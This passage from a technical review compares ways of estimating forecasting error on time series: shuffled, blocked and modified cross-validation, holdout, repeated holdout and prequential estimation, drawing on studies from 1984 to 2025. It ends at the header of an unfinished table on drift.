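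Racine showed that this form is consistent for stationary series in general, meaning that the probability of selecting the best model approaches one as the series grows. In his simulations the gap helped only on series longer than about 500 values. With 5,000 values, it raised the probability of choosing the correct model by 10%. Bergmeir and Benítez objected that forecasters seldom have series that long.

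### The 2012 comparison

Bergmeir and Benítez wanted to know whether the theoretical problems with cross-validation cause noticeable errors in practice. They compared six procedures:

| Procedure | What it tests on |
|---|---|
| Shuffled cross-validation | five random folds in turn |
| Blocked cross-validation | five unbroken blocks in turn |
| Modified cross-validation | five random folds in turn, without the training rows close to test rows |
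| Holdout | the last of the five blocks only |
| Second block | the second of the five blocks only |
| Second fold | one of the five random folds only |

The last two procedures are meant to separate possible causes of error. If the process changes over time, holdout and the second block should give different results. If scattered test rows leak, the second fold should give lower estimates than the second block. Comparing one test set with five shows how much the extra testing helps.

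Each procedure estimated the loss of four forecasting methods: a linear autoregression, the lasso (a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients), a support vector regression and a small neural network. Bergmeir and Benítez used 80 artificial series and 29 real ones. Forty of the artificial series depended on their last one to five values, and the other forty on their last ten to thirty. The real series, which included laser measurements, tunnel traffic and airport delays, came from two forecasting competitions. Bergmeir and Benítez kept only real series that passed the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, a test for a type of non-stationarity in which the effect of a shock never fades. They withheld the last 20% of each series and compared the one-step-ahead loss there with the estimates.

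The table shows how much the later loss exceeded the estimate in the median case, so a positive figure means the estimate was too low. The relative error is the model's mean absolute error divided by that of a naive forecast.

| Series | Loss | Shuffled | Blocked | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 1–5 lags | RMSE | +1.2% | +1.5% | +0.6% |
| Artificial, 10–30 lags | RMSE | +2.2% | +2.7% | +1.7% |
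| Real | RMSE | +6.1% | +4.6% | +6.0% |
| Artificial, 1–5 lags | Relative error | −6.7% | −6.2% | −6.9% |
| Artificial, 10–30 lags | Relative error | −7.2% | −7.5% | −9.8% |
| Real | Relative error | +2.2% | +0.3% | +0.5% |

For RMSE, the three procedures are never more than 1.5 percentage points apart. If leakage had badly distorted shuffled cross-validation, its estimates would have been clearly lower than the others. Switching from RMSE to the relative error changes the figures for the artificial series by 7 to 12 points, so the choice of loss affected the bias more than the choice of procedure did.

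All the RMSE estimates were slightly too low, including those from holdout, which can't leak in this setting. One likely reason is that each procedure also chose the settings of the lasso, the support vector regression and the neural network from up to 20 combinations and reported the lowest loss. The lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low.

The procedures differed more in spread. Those that used a single test set gave more scattered estimates, whether that set came from the end of the series, the middle or a random draw. Bergmeir and Benítez tested the differences in spread for four loss measures on each of the three groups of series. Blocked cross-validation and holdout differed at the 5% level in six of the twelve comparisons, and a seventh was on the threshold. Shuffled cross-validation and holdout differed in five, and the two forms of cross-validation did not differ at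 that level in any.

Testing at the end gave much the same results as testing on the second block, which Bergmeir and Benítez say is unsurprising for stationary series. The artificial series were also long, with 1,000 values each, so even the holdout tested 160 rows. With shorter series, the extra tests would probably have helped more, and there would probably have been more leakage.

Bergmeir and Benítez saw no visible problem with shuffled cross-validation, but they recommend the blocked form, combined with a check that the series is stationary. Blocked cross-validation keeps the extra tests and confines leakage to the edges of the blocks, where a gap can largely remove it. Modified cross-validation discards so many rows that they couldn't run it on the series with ten to thirty lags.

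### Forecasting the direction of change

Some users care mainly about whether a quantity will rise or fall. An investor who buys a share because a model predicts its price will rise can profit even if the predicted price is inaccurate. Scoring only the direction discards most of the information in each forecast, so the forecaster learns even less than usual from a short test block.

Bergmeir, Costantini and Benítez (2014), in *On the usefulness of cross-validation for directional forecast evaluation*, compared five-fold blocked cross-validation with a holdout for estimating how well a model forecasts the direction of change. Their direction score averages +1 for each correct call and −1 for each wrong one. A second score multiplies each +1 or −1 by the size of the actual change, so that large moves count for more. They generated 1,000 series for each of 13 lengths from 50 to 600 values, hid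 the last 30% of each series, and measured the root mean squared difference between the estimated score and the score on the hidden data.

Bergmeir (2013), in the doctoral thesis *New Approaches in Time Series Forecasting*, gives these gaps for series of 100 values, from the manuscript of the study:

| Model | Score | Blocked cross-validation | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-lag autoregression | Direction | 0.182 | 0.276 |
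| Three-lag autoregression | Weighted by size | 0.905 | 1.182 |
| Two-lag model of two related series | Direction | 0.216 | 0.313 |
| Two-lag model of two related series | Weighted by size | 0.277 | 0.397 |

A gap of 0.182 in the direction score means a difference of 9 percentage points in the share of correct calls, and a gap of 0.276 means 14 points. The advantage was largest on short series. It hardly depended on whether the fitted autoregression had one lag or five, although the process that generated the series had three.

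The number of test rows alone can explain nearly all of this advantage. With 100 values, the hidden part has 30 rows, the holdout tests 14 and blocked cross-validation tests 70. If correct calls were independent, the holdout's typical gap would be √(1/14 + 1/30) / √(1/70 + 1/30) ≈ 1.48 times that of blocked cross-validation. In the simulation, it was 1.51 times for the three-lag model.

The study also applied both procedures to three models of the UK's quarterly interest rate from 1965 to early 2011. Under the holdout, two models tied on every score and the third was slightly behind. The scores imply that the holdout had 36 test quarters, and that the tied models predicted the direction correctly in 21 of them and the third model in 20. Blocked cross-validation separated all three models, and on the simple direction score it ranked the holdout's last-placed model first. No later data were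 available to check which ranking was right. The interest rate also passed the stationarity test only at the 10% level, so it is a doubtful example of a stationary series.

### Why leaving out rows can be harmless

The 2012 comparison found little sign of leakage in shuffled cross-validation, even though neighbouring rows of a lag table share values. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2015), in *A Note on the Validity of Cross-Validation for Evaluating Time Series Prediction*, offered an explanation, which became the 2018 paper. The argument has three premises:

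1. The model is purely autoregressive, so its only inputs are past values of the series. Each row of the lag table is then complete in itself, and the forecaster can delete any rows and fit a regression to the rest. Exponential smoothing, which updates its forecast at every step, needs an unbroken history, so the argument doesn't cover it.
2. The series is stationary, so the left-out rows follow the same rule as future ones.
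3. The model has enough lags for its errors to be uncorrelated. In the strict version, each error has mean zero given everything that happened before it.

To see what follows, let μ be the best possible forecast for a left-out row, m the forecast of the model fitted without that row, and ε the unpredictable part of the outcome. The squared error on the row is then

(μ + ε − m)² = ε² + 2(μ − m)ε + (μ − m)²

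The first term averages to the noise variance, which no model can avoid. The last term is the loss from estimating the coefficients. Bergmeir and colleagues show that, under the third premise, this loss behaves as it would with independent data, even if the rows are correlated. If the middle term averages to about zero, cross-validation estimates the noise plus the estimation loss, which is the loss the model will incur on new data.

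The middle term is where leakage would appear. Suppose that row 41 is a test row for a one-lag model. Training row 42 has y₄₁ as its input, and y₄₁ contains ε₄₁, the noise in the test outcome. The effect of row 42 on the middle term is roughly proportional to the product

y₄₀ × ε₄₁ × y₄₁ × ε₄₂

Everything in this product except ε₄₂ is known by row 41, and ε₄₂ has mean zero whatever happened before it. The product therefore averages to zero, even though the two rows share a value. The same reasoning applies to every other training row, because the later of the two errors is always unpredictable from the rest of the product.

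### When the model lacks lags that it needs

If each value of a process is 0.3 times the sum of the previous three values, plus noise, then values one, two or three steps apart have a correlation of 0.75. The best one-lag model therefore forecasts 0.75 times the last value. Its errors include what the second and third lags would have explained, so errors one step apart have a correlation of −0.32, those two steps apart 0.11 and those three steps apart 0.24.

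The error in row 42 is now partly predictable from the error in row 41, so the product above no longer averages to zero. For 200 rows with normally distributed noise, a first-order approximation gives an under-estimate of about 3% of the squared loss for shuffled five-fold cross-validation and about 1% for the blocked form. The bias is small because the model can use the leaked information only through its one coefficient. A flexible model that lacks important lags could use more of it.

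Extra lags do not cause this problem. If a ten-lag model is fitted to the same process, its seven unnecessary coefficients should be close to zero and its errors remain uncorrelated. Bergmeir and colleagues therefore consider their condition easy to meet in machine learning, where forecasters often start with more inputs than they need and use cross-validation to guard against over-fitting.

The condition that a model's errors be uncorrelated became more prominent over time. The 2015 abstract said only that the usual machine-learning set-up makes K-fold cross-validation possible. In R-bloggers' *cross validation for time series* (2016), Hyndman wrote that the method can be applied to any model whose predictors are lagged values of the series. The 2018 abstract adds the condition, and the one-lag example shows why it matters.

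### The 2018 simulation and the residual test

Bergmeir and colleagues tested the argument on 1,000 simulated series of 200 values from each of three stationary processes: a three-lag autoregression, a moving average that mixes the current shock with the previous one, and a seasonal process that depends on the value twelve steps earlier. They compared the signed and absolute errors of cross-validation with those of a holdout.

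When the fitted model suited the process, shuffled cross-validation had smaller absolute errors than the holdout and also did better than modified cross-validation. The moving-average process was a fair test of the third premise because a few lags come close to reproducing it, but no finite number does so exactly.

Cross-validation did badly on the seasonal process. The fitted models had at most five lags, so none could use the value from twelve steps earlier, and their errors were strongly correlated. The signed errors of the cross-validation estimates were negative on average, meaning that they under-estimated the models' loss. Bergmeir and colleagues advise against using it on models that under-fit this badly.

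They recommend checking the residuals, the model's errors on the data, for serial correlation before trusting the estimate. Caceres and Hyndman describe a Ljung–Box test for this in *CVar*, the manual page for an R function that carries out the method. The test adds up the squared correlations between residuals at different lags, or distances in time. It covers 24 lags by default, and Caceres and Hyndman suggest 20 for yearly data. A significant result is a sign that the model under-fits and that cross-validation may under-estimate its loss.

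In the one-lag example with 200 rows, a Ljung–Box test over three lags would give a statistic of about 35, above the 5% threshold of about 6, so the forecaster would almost certainly notice the missing lags. A missing seasonal lag is easier to overlook if the test covers fewer lags than the length of the season. Passing the test doesn't prove that the errors are uncorrelated, and the test isn't designed to detect drift.

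### A remaining bias on short series

*A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation* (Lusompa, 2025) shows that, even for a correct one-lag model, uncorrelated errors aren't enough to make the middle term average exactly to zero, except when the left-out row is the last one. The estimated coefficient is a ratio. The argument about products covers its numerator, but its denominator is the sum of the squared inputs, and those inputs include y₄₁ and every later value that ε₄₁ helped to produce.

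This bias disappears as the series grows, so it doesn't undermine the large-sample case for cross-validation. Lusompa proves that the bias exists but doesn't measure its size. The bias can differ between candidate models, so it could affect which one a forecaster chooses. For short series, Lusompa suggests block methods such as the one from 1994.

*Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors* (2023) notes that large-sample results support both ordinary cross-validation and the forms designed for time series, but do not account for how much the estimates vary in realistically sized samples. Simulations such as those of 2014 and 2018 are therefore better evidence than the theorem for samples of 100 or 200 observations.

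### The choice of rival and of series

All three studies compared cross-validation with a single holdout. Cerqueira and colleagues, who later compared the estimators on 174 real series, objected that this favours cross-validation because it averages over several test sets. The calculation for the 2014 study supports their objection, since cross-validation's advantage there was about what testing on 70 rows instead of 14 would produce. A forward scheme with several test periods would also test on more rows than a single holdout.

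Bergmeir and Benítez discussed schemes that refit the model as the test moves forward, but left them out because their experiment fitted each model once and then only updated its inputs. They considered this the normal way to use a forecasting model. Their results therefore support cross-validation over the evaluation that forecasters used most often, but don't show whether it is better than repeated forward tests.

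They excluded real series that failed the stationarity test, and expected both cross-validation and the forecasting models to do poorly on such series. They argued that the forecaster should first remove the trend and seasonality, or difference the series (replace each value with its change from the previous one). Their recommendation of blocked cross-validation applies to the transformed series.

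Differencing doesn't help if the relationship between past and future values changes. Bergmeir wrote in the thesis that a sliding window is especially useful for series that change slowly. Neither the 2012 nor the 2014 study tested a sliding window.

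## The case for repeated tests on later data

A forecaster can run more tests than a single holdout allows by moving the origin (the point where the training data end) and testing again, without training on data from after the test period. *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (Tashman, 2000) gave the standard argument for doing so. Researchers had considered which series and error measures to use, but they hadn't formally analysed how to run the test itself. This made accuracy studies hard to replicate and compare.

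For a single series, Tashman recommended rolling origins, several test periods, and recalibration, which means re-estimating the model's coefficients each time the origin moves. Updating takes less computation because it keeps the old coefficients and only feeds new observations into the model. Few forecasting programs of the time ran such tests adequately, and general statistical packages and spreadsheet add-ins did especially badly.

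Testing only on later data matters most when the loss is changing. Suppose a town's daily water use rises steadily from 100 to 200 units over 100 visible days and keeps rising at the same rate for 43 hidden days. If the model's typical error is always 5% of the level, its loss on the hidden days is about 11.1 units. Blocked cross-validation tests on all 100 visible days and estimates a loss of 7.5, which is 32% too low. Repeated holdout tests on only the last 40 days and estimates about 9.0, or 19% too low. A single holdout on the last 30 days estimates about 9.3, or 16% too low.

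The single holdout comes closest here because the loss rises smoothly. An unusual event in the last 30 days would distort its estimate more than an average over several origins. The forecaster can choose the test periods by hand, for example one in each phase of the business cycle, or draw them at random, as repeated holdout does.

### The design of the 2020 comparison

*A Comparative Study of Performance Estimation Methods for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and colleagues, 2017) compared ten estimators on 53 real series. The forward schemes ranked better than cross-validation, though not significantly. Cerqueira and colleagues extended the comparison to 62 series in 2019 and to 174 in the version published in 2020. The results below come from the 2020 version unless another year is given.

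Of the 174 series, 149 came from the public Time Series Data Library and 25 from the team's earlier work. They cover finance, physics, economics, energy and weather. Each has at least 500 observations, and Cerqueira and colleagues cut the longest ones to 4,000. The wavelet test described earlier classified 97 series as stationary and 77 as non-stationary.

The team ran 11 of the estimators described earlier, with ten folds or repetitions, on the first 70% of each series and measured the later loss, in RMSE, on the rest. The learning methods were Cubist, a rule-based regression that fits a linear formula under each of its if-then rules; a random forest of 100 trees; and a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients. The main results are for Cubist, and the other two methods gave similar ones.

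Besides average ranks, Cerqueira and colleagues used a Bayesian signed-rank test to compare each estimator with repeated holdout. From the differences between the two across all the series, the test calculates the probability that repeated holdout is better, that the other estimator is better, and that the two are practically the same. They counted any difference of less than 2.5% as practically the same, a threshold they describe as arbitrary.

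### Results on artificial series

The artificial series came from a repeat of the 2018 simulation by Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, with 200 values per series and the same three stationary processes. The single holdout ranked behind cross-validation on all three, as it had in 2018. The other forward schemes, which the 2018 simulation did not include, did much better than the holdout.

| Process | Best average rank | Next |
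|---|---|---|
| Three-lag autoregression | Prequential, growing blocks with a gap | The other two block forms of prequential estimation |
| Moving average | hv-blocked cross-validation | Blocked cross-validation |
| Seasonal, twelve steps | Prequential, sliding blocks | Blocked and hv-blocked cross-validation |

On the autoregression, repeated holdout also ranked ahead of shuffled cross-validation. On the seasonal process, the methods' average ranks were close and their individual ranks varied a lot from series to series, so the order means little.

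The good results for sliding blocks are surprising because, with 200 values, 70% of them visible and ten blocks, each model trains on only about 14 rows, and the learning curve implies a large over-estimate at that size. Either the rule-based method falls back on very simple rules when it has few rows, or random variation in the hidden 30% masks the bias.

The 2017 study shows the effect of small training sets more clearly. It tested repeated holdout with 42% of the data used for training and with 14%. On artificial autoregressions of 700 values, a neural network's median signed error was +0.064 with the larger training sets and +0.177 with the smaller ones. On the moving-average process, the errors were +0.090 and +0.276. Cutting the training data to a third therefore made the over-estimate about three times as large.

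### Results on real series

Stationarity made a clear difference on the real series. The table compares the 2020 results with those from 2019, when the team had 31 stationary and 31 non-stationary series.

| | Best average rank | Also ranked well | At or near the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, 31 series (2019) | Shuffled cross-validation | Repeated holdout | |
| Stationary, 97 series (2020) | Blocked cross-validation | hv-blocked cross-validation | Shuffled and modified cross-validation |
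| Non-stationary, 31 series (2019) | Holdout and repeated holdout | | Shuffled cross-validation |
| Non-stationary, 77 series (2020) | Repeated holdout | Blocked and hv-blocked cross-validation | Shuffled cross-validation |

On the stationary series in the 2020 study, repeated holdout did better in the signed-rank test than every estimator except the two blocked forms of cross-validation, which did better than it. On the non-stationary series, it did better than all the others. Repeated holdout also ranked ahead of the single holdout in both groups, as Tashman's advice would suggest. Among the prequential schemes, growing blocks had the best average rank, ahead of refitting after every observation, sliding the window and leaving a gap.

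On stationary series, blocked cross-validation beats repeated holdout by roughly the margin that sampling error alone would produce, because it tests every visible row. With 100 visible rows, 43 hidden ones and independent errors, its estimate should typically be off by about a quarter less. This advantage remains on non-stationary series, but there blocked cross-validation also tests old rows and trains on later ones. Repeated holdout never tests the first 60% of the visible rows, so its estimate reflects more recent conditions.

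Repeated holdout's lead over the single holdout is harder to explain. With 100 visible rows, its ten random windows of ten rows overlap so much that they cover only about 36 different rows on average, some far more often than others. If errors are independent, the result is about as precise as a test on 30 rows, the size of the single holdout. On longer series, repeated holdout is slightly less precise than the single holdout.

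Any real advantage must therefore come from something other than the amount of test data. Losses on real series may stay high or low for periods at a time, which would make windows spread over 40% of the history more representative than one block of 30%. Another possible explanation is that repeated holdout averages ten separate RMSEs. A single large shock affects that average less than it affects one RMSE calculated over all the test rows. The comparison wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

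### Whether the estimates are too high or too low

In the 2020 results, most estimators tended to over-estimate the later loss, as expected from the learning curve. Shuffled and modified cross-validation tended to under-estimate it, as did the two prequential forms that go one observation at a time. These prequential forms probably come out too low because they keep updating the model, while the final model stays fixed over the hidden rows.

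These tendencies changed between versions of the study. The 2017 figures are median signed errors in RMSE on the 53 real series, and the last two columns give the general tendency in the later versions.

| Estimator | Neural network (2017) | Regression tree (2017) | Linear model (2017) | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled cross-validation | −0.016 | −0.126 | −0.034 | Too low | Too low |
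| Blocked cross-validation | −0.016 | −0.015 | −0.040 | Too low | Too high |
| hv-blocked cross-validation | −0.016 | −0.010 | −0.045 | Too low | Too high |
| Modified cross-validation | +0.006 | +0.007 | −0.011 | Too low | Too low |
| Holdout | +0.009 | +0.006 | −0.006 | Too high | Too high |
| Repeated holdout, 42% training | 0.000 | +0.009 | −0.020 | Too high | Too high |
| Prequential, growing blocks | −0.084 | +0.005 | −0.043 | Too high | Too high |
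| Prequential, one observation at a time, growing | +0.005 | +0.009 | +0.004 | Too high | Too low |
| Prequential, one observation at a time, sliding | +0.005 | +0.007 | +0.005 | Too high | Too low |

Only shuffled cross-validation gave estimates that were too low throughout. Between 2019 and 2020, estimates from the blocked forms of cross-validation went from too low to too high, while those from the observation-by-observation forms went from too high to too low. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that a shuffled estimate is optimistic, but shouldn't assume that blocked cross-validation errs in a particular direction.

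The sizes in the 2017 columns are hard to interpret because the series have different units. An error of 0.01 is large for the daily stock returns but may be negligible for the water consumption series. The signs are more informative, and they agree with a 2018 study by Mozetič and others that used Twitter data. Cerqueira and colleagues report that, in that study, every form of cross-validation tended to under-estimate the error and the forward schemes tended to over-estimate it.

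In the 2017 study's seasonal process, the models again had too few lags to cover the season. For the linear model, the median signed error in RMSE was −41.9 with shuffled cross-validation and −37.0 with blocked cross-validation, against −1.1 with holdout and +2.7 with repeated holdout, on series with values of roughly 7,000 to 11,000. This fits the warning by Bergmeir and colleagues about models that under-fit. But for the neural network, every estimator was too low, and repeated holdout was further off (−111.5) than shuffled cross-validation (−77.0).

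### Length and other characteristics of the series

To check whether cross-validation has a larger advantage on short series, Cerqueira and colleagues took the 90 series with at least 1,000 observations and cut them to exactly 1,000. They gave the estimators the first 100 observations and measured the loss on the next 100. They repeated this with the first 200 observations, then 300, and so on to the end of the series. The estimators' relative positions stayed about the same, and the team concluded that series length isn't crucial to the choice of estimator.

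This test could easily miss an effect of length, because the hidden part always has 100 rows. Even a perfect estimate of the model's expected squared error would typically differ from the average over 100 rows by about 14%. If errors are independent, the holdout's typical error should be about 1.5 times that of blocked cross-validation with 100 visible rows, but only about 1.1 times with 900, because most of the error then comes from the hidden rows.

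Other results from the same researchers are mixed on whether the length of the series matters. In 2017, Cerqueira and colleagues attributed the weaker performance of cross-validation partly to their use of 700 values instead of 200, and argued that its benefits are clearer on small data sets. In 2019 they varied the length of artificial series from 100 to 3,000 values and saw no noticeable effect. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021) studied which estimator picks the best model, and found that length is an important factor. All the real series in the 2020 study had at least 500 observations, so its main results are weak evidence about the short monthly or quarterly series that many businesses have.

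To find other characteristics that could guide the choice, the team fitted a decision tree that predicts the best estimator for a series from its trend, skewness, serial correlation, stationarity and several other features. Blocked cross-validation was the best estimator on more of the 174 series than any other. The tree's first split was on kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. For series with a kurtosis of 2 or less, the tree predicted that prequential estimation with a sliding window, one observation at a time, would be best.

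A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, a straight-line trend about 1.8 and a regular wave 1.5, so the split may pick out series dominated by a trend or a cycle. But the tree chooses among 11 estimators with only about 16 series for each, which makes it easy to fit noise. The 2019 tree, fitted to 62 series, split first on a different characteristic, a comparison of two kinds of moving average, and mostly recommended the two holdout forms. The team presents the tree as a description of the data and didn't test it on new series.

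### Why shuffled cross-validation did badly on stationary series

Shuffled cross-validation is valid under the theorem on autoregressions when the series is stationary and the model's errors are uncorrelated. Yet shuffled cross-validation was among the worst estimators on the 97 stationary series of 2020, possibly because models' errors on real series are often correlated. For example, the method of false nearest neighbours may choose too few lags for an hourly series with a weekly pattern, which needs a lag of 168. The errors are then correlated, and a flexible method such as a random forest can use neighbouring rows to forecast the test rows.

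Another possible reason is how the error was calculated. Cerqueira published code for the study in *Time Series Forecasting Performance Estimation*. The code differs from the paper in several details, such as using 30 folds instead of ten, so it may not be the exact version that produced the published results. Instead of RMSE, it uses the model's average absolute error divided by the average difference between successive rows of the training data, as MASE does.

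Shuffled cross-validation randomises the order of the training rows, so successive rows are no longer neighbours in time. On a series that changes slowly, this makes the differences between successive rows much larger, and the scaled loss, which divides by these differences, becomes too small. For a stationary, normally distributed series, the scaled loss is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between neighbouring values. With ρ = 0.9, the estimate is about a third of what it should be. The loss measured on later data is unaffected, because its training rows stay in order.

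If the published results came from this code, the problem would affect the shuffled and modified forms of cross-validation but barely affect the blocked forms. That matches the 2020 results, in which the shuffled and modified forms were the worst on stationary series and the only cross-validation schemes whose estimates were too low. A change of loss between versions could also explain why shuffled cross-validation ranked best on the stationary series of 2019. However, shuffled cross-validation still ranked ahead of the holdout on the artificial series, which is some evidence against this explanation. The 2020 study also had more series, which could have changed the ranking without any error in the code.

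The code for modified cross-validation seems to have a separate fault. It finds the positions of each test row's neighbours in the original order, but then deletes the rows at those positions in the shuffled table. This removes more or less random rows and leaves most of the neighbours in the training data, which would explain why the estimates were too low even though the scheme was designed to prevent leakage.

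When a standard test calls for it, the code also differences a series before testing whether it is stationary. A steadily growing series can therefore count as stationary, although the rule-based method still has to forecast its original values. On such a series, shuffled cross-validation tests the model at levels it has already seen, while the hidden data lie above them. The script also runs the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, which the paper doesn't mention, and seems to interpret its result backwards, counting a series as non-stationary when the test finds evidence that the effects of shocks fade.

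These problems don't justify using shuffled cross-validation in general. In 2017 the team used a different software package, and shuffled cross-validation still gave the least reliable estimates on real series. But the 2020 ranking is weak evidence against the theorem, and the division into 97 stationary and 77 non-stationary series may be less accurate than it looks.

### One hidden stretch and average ranks

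Luck in the hidden 30% of a series affects every estimator's error and can also decide their ranking. Suppose a model's true expected loss is 10, and three estimators give estimates of 9, 10 and 12. If the hidden stretch is calm and the measured loss is 8, the estimate of 9 ranks first and the estimate of 12 last. If the stretch is turbulent and the measured loss is 13, the order reverses. Each estimator's average rank over the two series is 2, even though the estimate of 10 is exactly right.

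Averaging over many series reduces this problem if the luck on one series is independent of the luck on another. The 2017 collection doesn't meet that condition well, because 30 of its 53 series come from three sources: ten aerospace share prices, 13 air-quality measurements from one Italian city and seven stock-market indices. A market shock in the hidden period would affect many of the share prices and indices at once. The signed-rank test in the 2020 study also treats each series as separate evidence, so it probably overstates the certainty of its results wherever series are related.

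No estimator was best for all 174 series, and each one's rank varied widely. Repeated holdout did better on average for non-stationary series, but on many individual series another estimator came closer to the actual loss. Unlike the average ranks, the signed-rank test accounts for the size of the differences, but it was used only for comparisons with repeated holdout, so it doesn't directly compare, for example, blocked cross-validation with prequential estimation.

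## The case for prequential estimation

Prequential estimation, which tests a model on each block of data before training on it, began as a general theory of how to judge statistical methods. In *Present Position and Potential Developments*, Dawid (1984) proposed using any method to make forecasts and checking them one after another.

### Judging a forecaster by its record

Dawid's slides, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, describe the procedure as a loop. The forecaster uses the first i values of a series to forecast value i + 1, observes that value, and moves on to the next. At the end, an assessor compares all the forecasts with the outcomes. The assessment may depend only on these forecasts and outcomes, not on the theory behind the method or on what it would have forecast for another series. A weather forecaster who follows no formal system can therefore be graded in the same way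 as a statistical model.

A model can do well by this standard even if it describes the process wrongly. Dawid gives an example in which every pair of values has the same correlation. Suppose a thermometer with a fixed but unknown error takes readings, each with some random noise, in a room at constant temperature. No number of readings will reveal the room's true temperature. A model that averages past readings and treats them as independent gets both the temperature and the correlation wrong, but its forecasts of the next reading become nearly as good as possible because that reading contains the same error.

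In both cross-validation and prequential testing, no observation contributes to its own forecast. In cross-validation, however, row 3 helps to forecast row 8 and row 8 helps to forecast row 3. *Prequential Analysis*, a short summary of the prequential approach, treats this as an indirect form of the bias that arises when an observation contributes to its own forecast. In a prequential test, only the earlier row can help to forecast the later one, and the summary argues that this makes the results more reliable even when the data have no natural order.

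### Why the series need not be stationary

The average loss of the issued forecasts measures how they actually performed, whatever process produced the data, and it is also evidence about the model's expected loss. Each forecast has an expected loss given everything known just before the outcome. The actual loss may be higher or lower, but Li notes that the difference has mean zero whatever happened earlier. These differences largely cancel out over many forecasts, even if the values are correlated and the process drifts.

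For a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of wrong up-or-down calls, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far the average loss is likely to be from the average expected loss. After 1,000 forecasts, the two are within 0.043 of each other with a probability of at least 95%. Li adds that forecasters can use confidence sequences, intervals that stay valid however often someone checks the results. This matters for a model that people monitor every day.

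These guarantees cover the forecasts already issued. Using the record to estimate future loss also requires assuming that the model will do about as well in the future as it did in the past. A bakery's prequential record may accurately describe its model's loss over the last five years and still be a poor guide to the loss in the month after a rival closes.

### Choosing the size of a neural network

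Modha and Masry (1998), in *Prequential and Cross-Validated Regression Estimation*, compared the two approaches for choosing the number of hidden units in a neural network, which determines how complicated a curve the network can fit. They generated 300 independent points around a known curve and divided them into 12 blocks of 25. The prequential procedure trained on the earlier blocks and tested on the next one, while cross-validation left out each block in turn.

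| True curve | Sizes considered | Prequential choice | Cross-validation choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 1 to 20 units | 6 | 8 |
| With two jumps | 1 to 18 units | 12 | 18 |

On the smooth curve, the prequential loss had a clear minimum at six units. The cross-validation loss was almost flat, so a network with 20 units scored only slightly worse than one with eight, although the larger network fitted the true curve considerably worse. On the curve with jumps, cross-validation chose the largest network available, but both methods' choices followed the curve closely.

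Cross-validation also took about 12 times as long. The gap widens when data keep arriving, because the prequential loss needs only one more test for each new observation, while cross-validation has to be rerun in full. Modha and Masry concluded that prequential selection is more reliable in practice.

Their evidence for this is thin. They used one data set for each curve, and the data were independent, so the experiment doesn't show how either method performs on a time series. They also didn't compare either loss with the loss on new data. Their theorem slightly favours cross-validation, since its bound on the error of the fitted curve shrinks like √(ln n / n), while the prequential bound shrinks like ln n / √n. With 300 points, the prequential bound is about 2.4 times as large, ignoring the unknown constants.

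The order of the tests may partly explain the preference for smaller networks. Early tests score networks trained on little data, which hurts large networks most. The prequential loss in these runs also included 25 forecasts that each network made before any training.

### Removing the untrained model from the average

Early forecasts are a bigger problem when the aim is to estimate a model's current loss. The problem is familiar in work on data streams, which are series that keep growing while the model learns, such as readings from a network of sensors. The simplest prequential estimate is the running average of all losses so far:

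running average after i forecasts = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_i) / i

Here e₁ is the loss on the first forecast and e_i is the loss on the latest. If the model has improved, the large early losses keep the average above the model's current loss. For the five-lag autoregression in the earlier learning-curve example, with testing from row 21, the running average is about 4% too high after 200 rows and 0.9% too high after 2,000. This bias shrinks more slowly for models that learn slowly.

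One remedy is to average only the last w losses. This is a sliding window over test results, which is separate from a sliding window over training data, and a forecaster can use either one without the other. Another remedy is a fading factor α, a number slightly below 1 that shrinks the weight of every old loss each time a new one arrives:

S_i = e_i + α × S_{i−1}

N_i = 1 + α × N_{i−1}

fading average = S_i / N_i

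S and N start at zero. In the invented example below, a model's loss falls from 10 to 4 as it learns. The fading factor is 0.5, far lower than in practice, so that the effect is visible in five steps.

| Forecast | Loss | Running average | Average of last three | S | N | Fading average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 11.00 | 1.50 | 7.3 |
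| 3 | 4 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 9.50 | 1.75 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 8.75 | 1.88 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 4 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 8.38 | 1.94 | 4.3 |

After the fifth forecast, the running average is 40% too high, the fading average is 8% too high, and the three-loss window is exactly right. A more typical fading factor of 0.995 halves the weight of a loss every 138 forecasts. If errors are independent, this fading average is as precise as an average over the last 399 losses. The losses in both averages also have the same average age. The window requires storing 399 numbers, while the fading average requires storing only S and N.

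In experiments published in 2013, researchers tested prequential estimates on artificial streams with a decision tree that grows as examples arrive. While the process generating the data stayed the same, estimates with a window or a fading factor soon matched the error on a separate test set, and the exact window length or factor hardly mattered.

The researchers then changed the process abruptly partway through each stream and ran a test that raises an alarm when the error estimate climbs. They tried four streams with two versions of the tree. With the running average, the alarm went off in only one of the eight combinations. With a window of 1,000 to 5,000 losses or a fading factor between 0.9970 and 0.9994, it went off in nearly every run and never too early. Longer windows and higher factors delayed the alarm. Comparing a fast-fading average with a slow-fading one cut the delay from thousands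 of examples to hundreds, but it raised some false alarms and missed some changes.

The running average is too high for a model that is improving, but these missed alarms show that it is too low for one that is getting worse. If a model's loss is 4 for 10,000 forecasts and then jumps to 8, the running average is only 4.4 after another 1,000 forecasts, while the estimate with a fading factor of 0.995 is 7.97.

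### Why estimates that should be too high came out too low

In the 2020 comparison on 174 real series, the prequential methods that move forward one observation at a time gave estimates that were too low, although prequential estimates should be too high because of their smaller training sets. The likely explanation, which the study didn't test, is that the prequential procedure refitted the model after every observation, while the final model kept the same parameters for the whole hidden 30% of the series.

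The longest series in that comparison had 4,000 rows, of which 2,800 were visible and 1,200 hidden. If the process drifts so that a model's loss is 10 just after fitting and rises by 0.005 with each row, the final model's average loss over the hidden rows is 13. The estimates of this loss depend on how many rows after fitting the models were tested.

| Estimator | Average age of the model when tested | Estimate | Signed error |
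|---|---|---|---|
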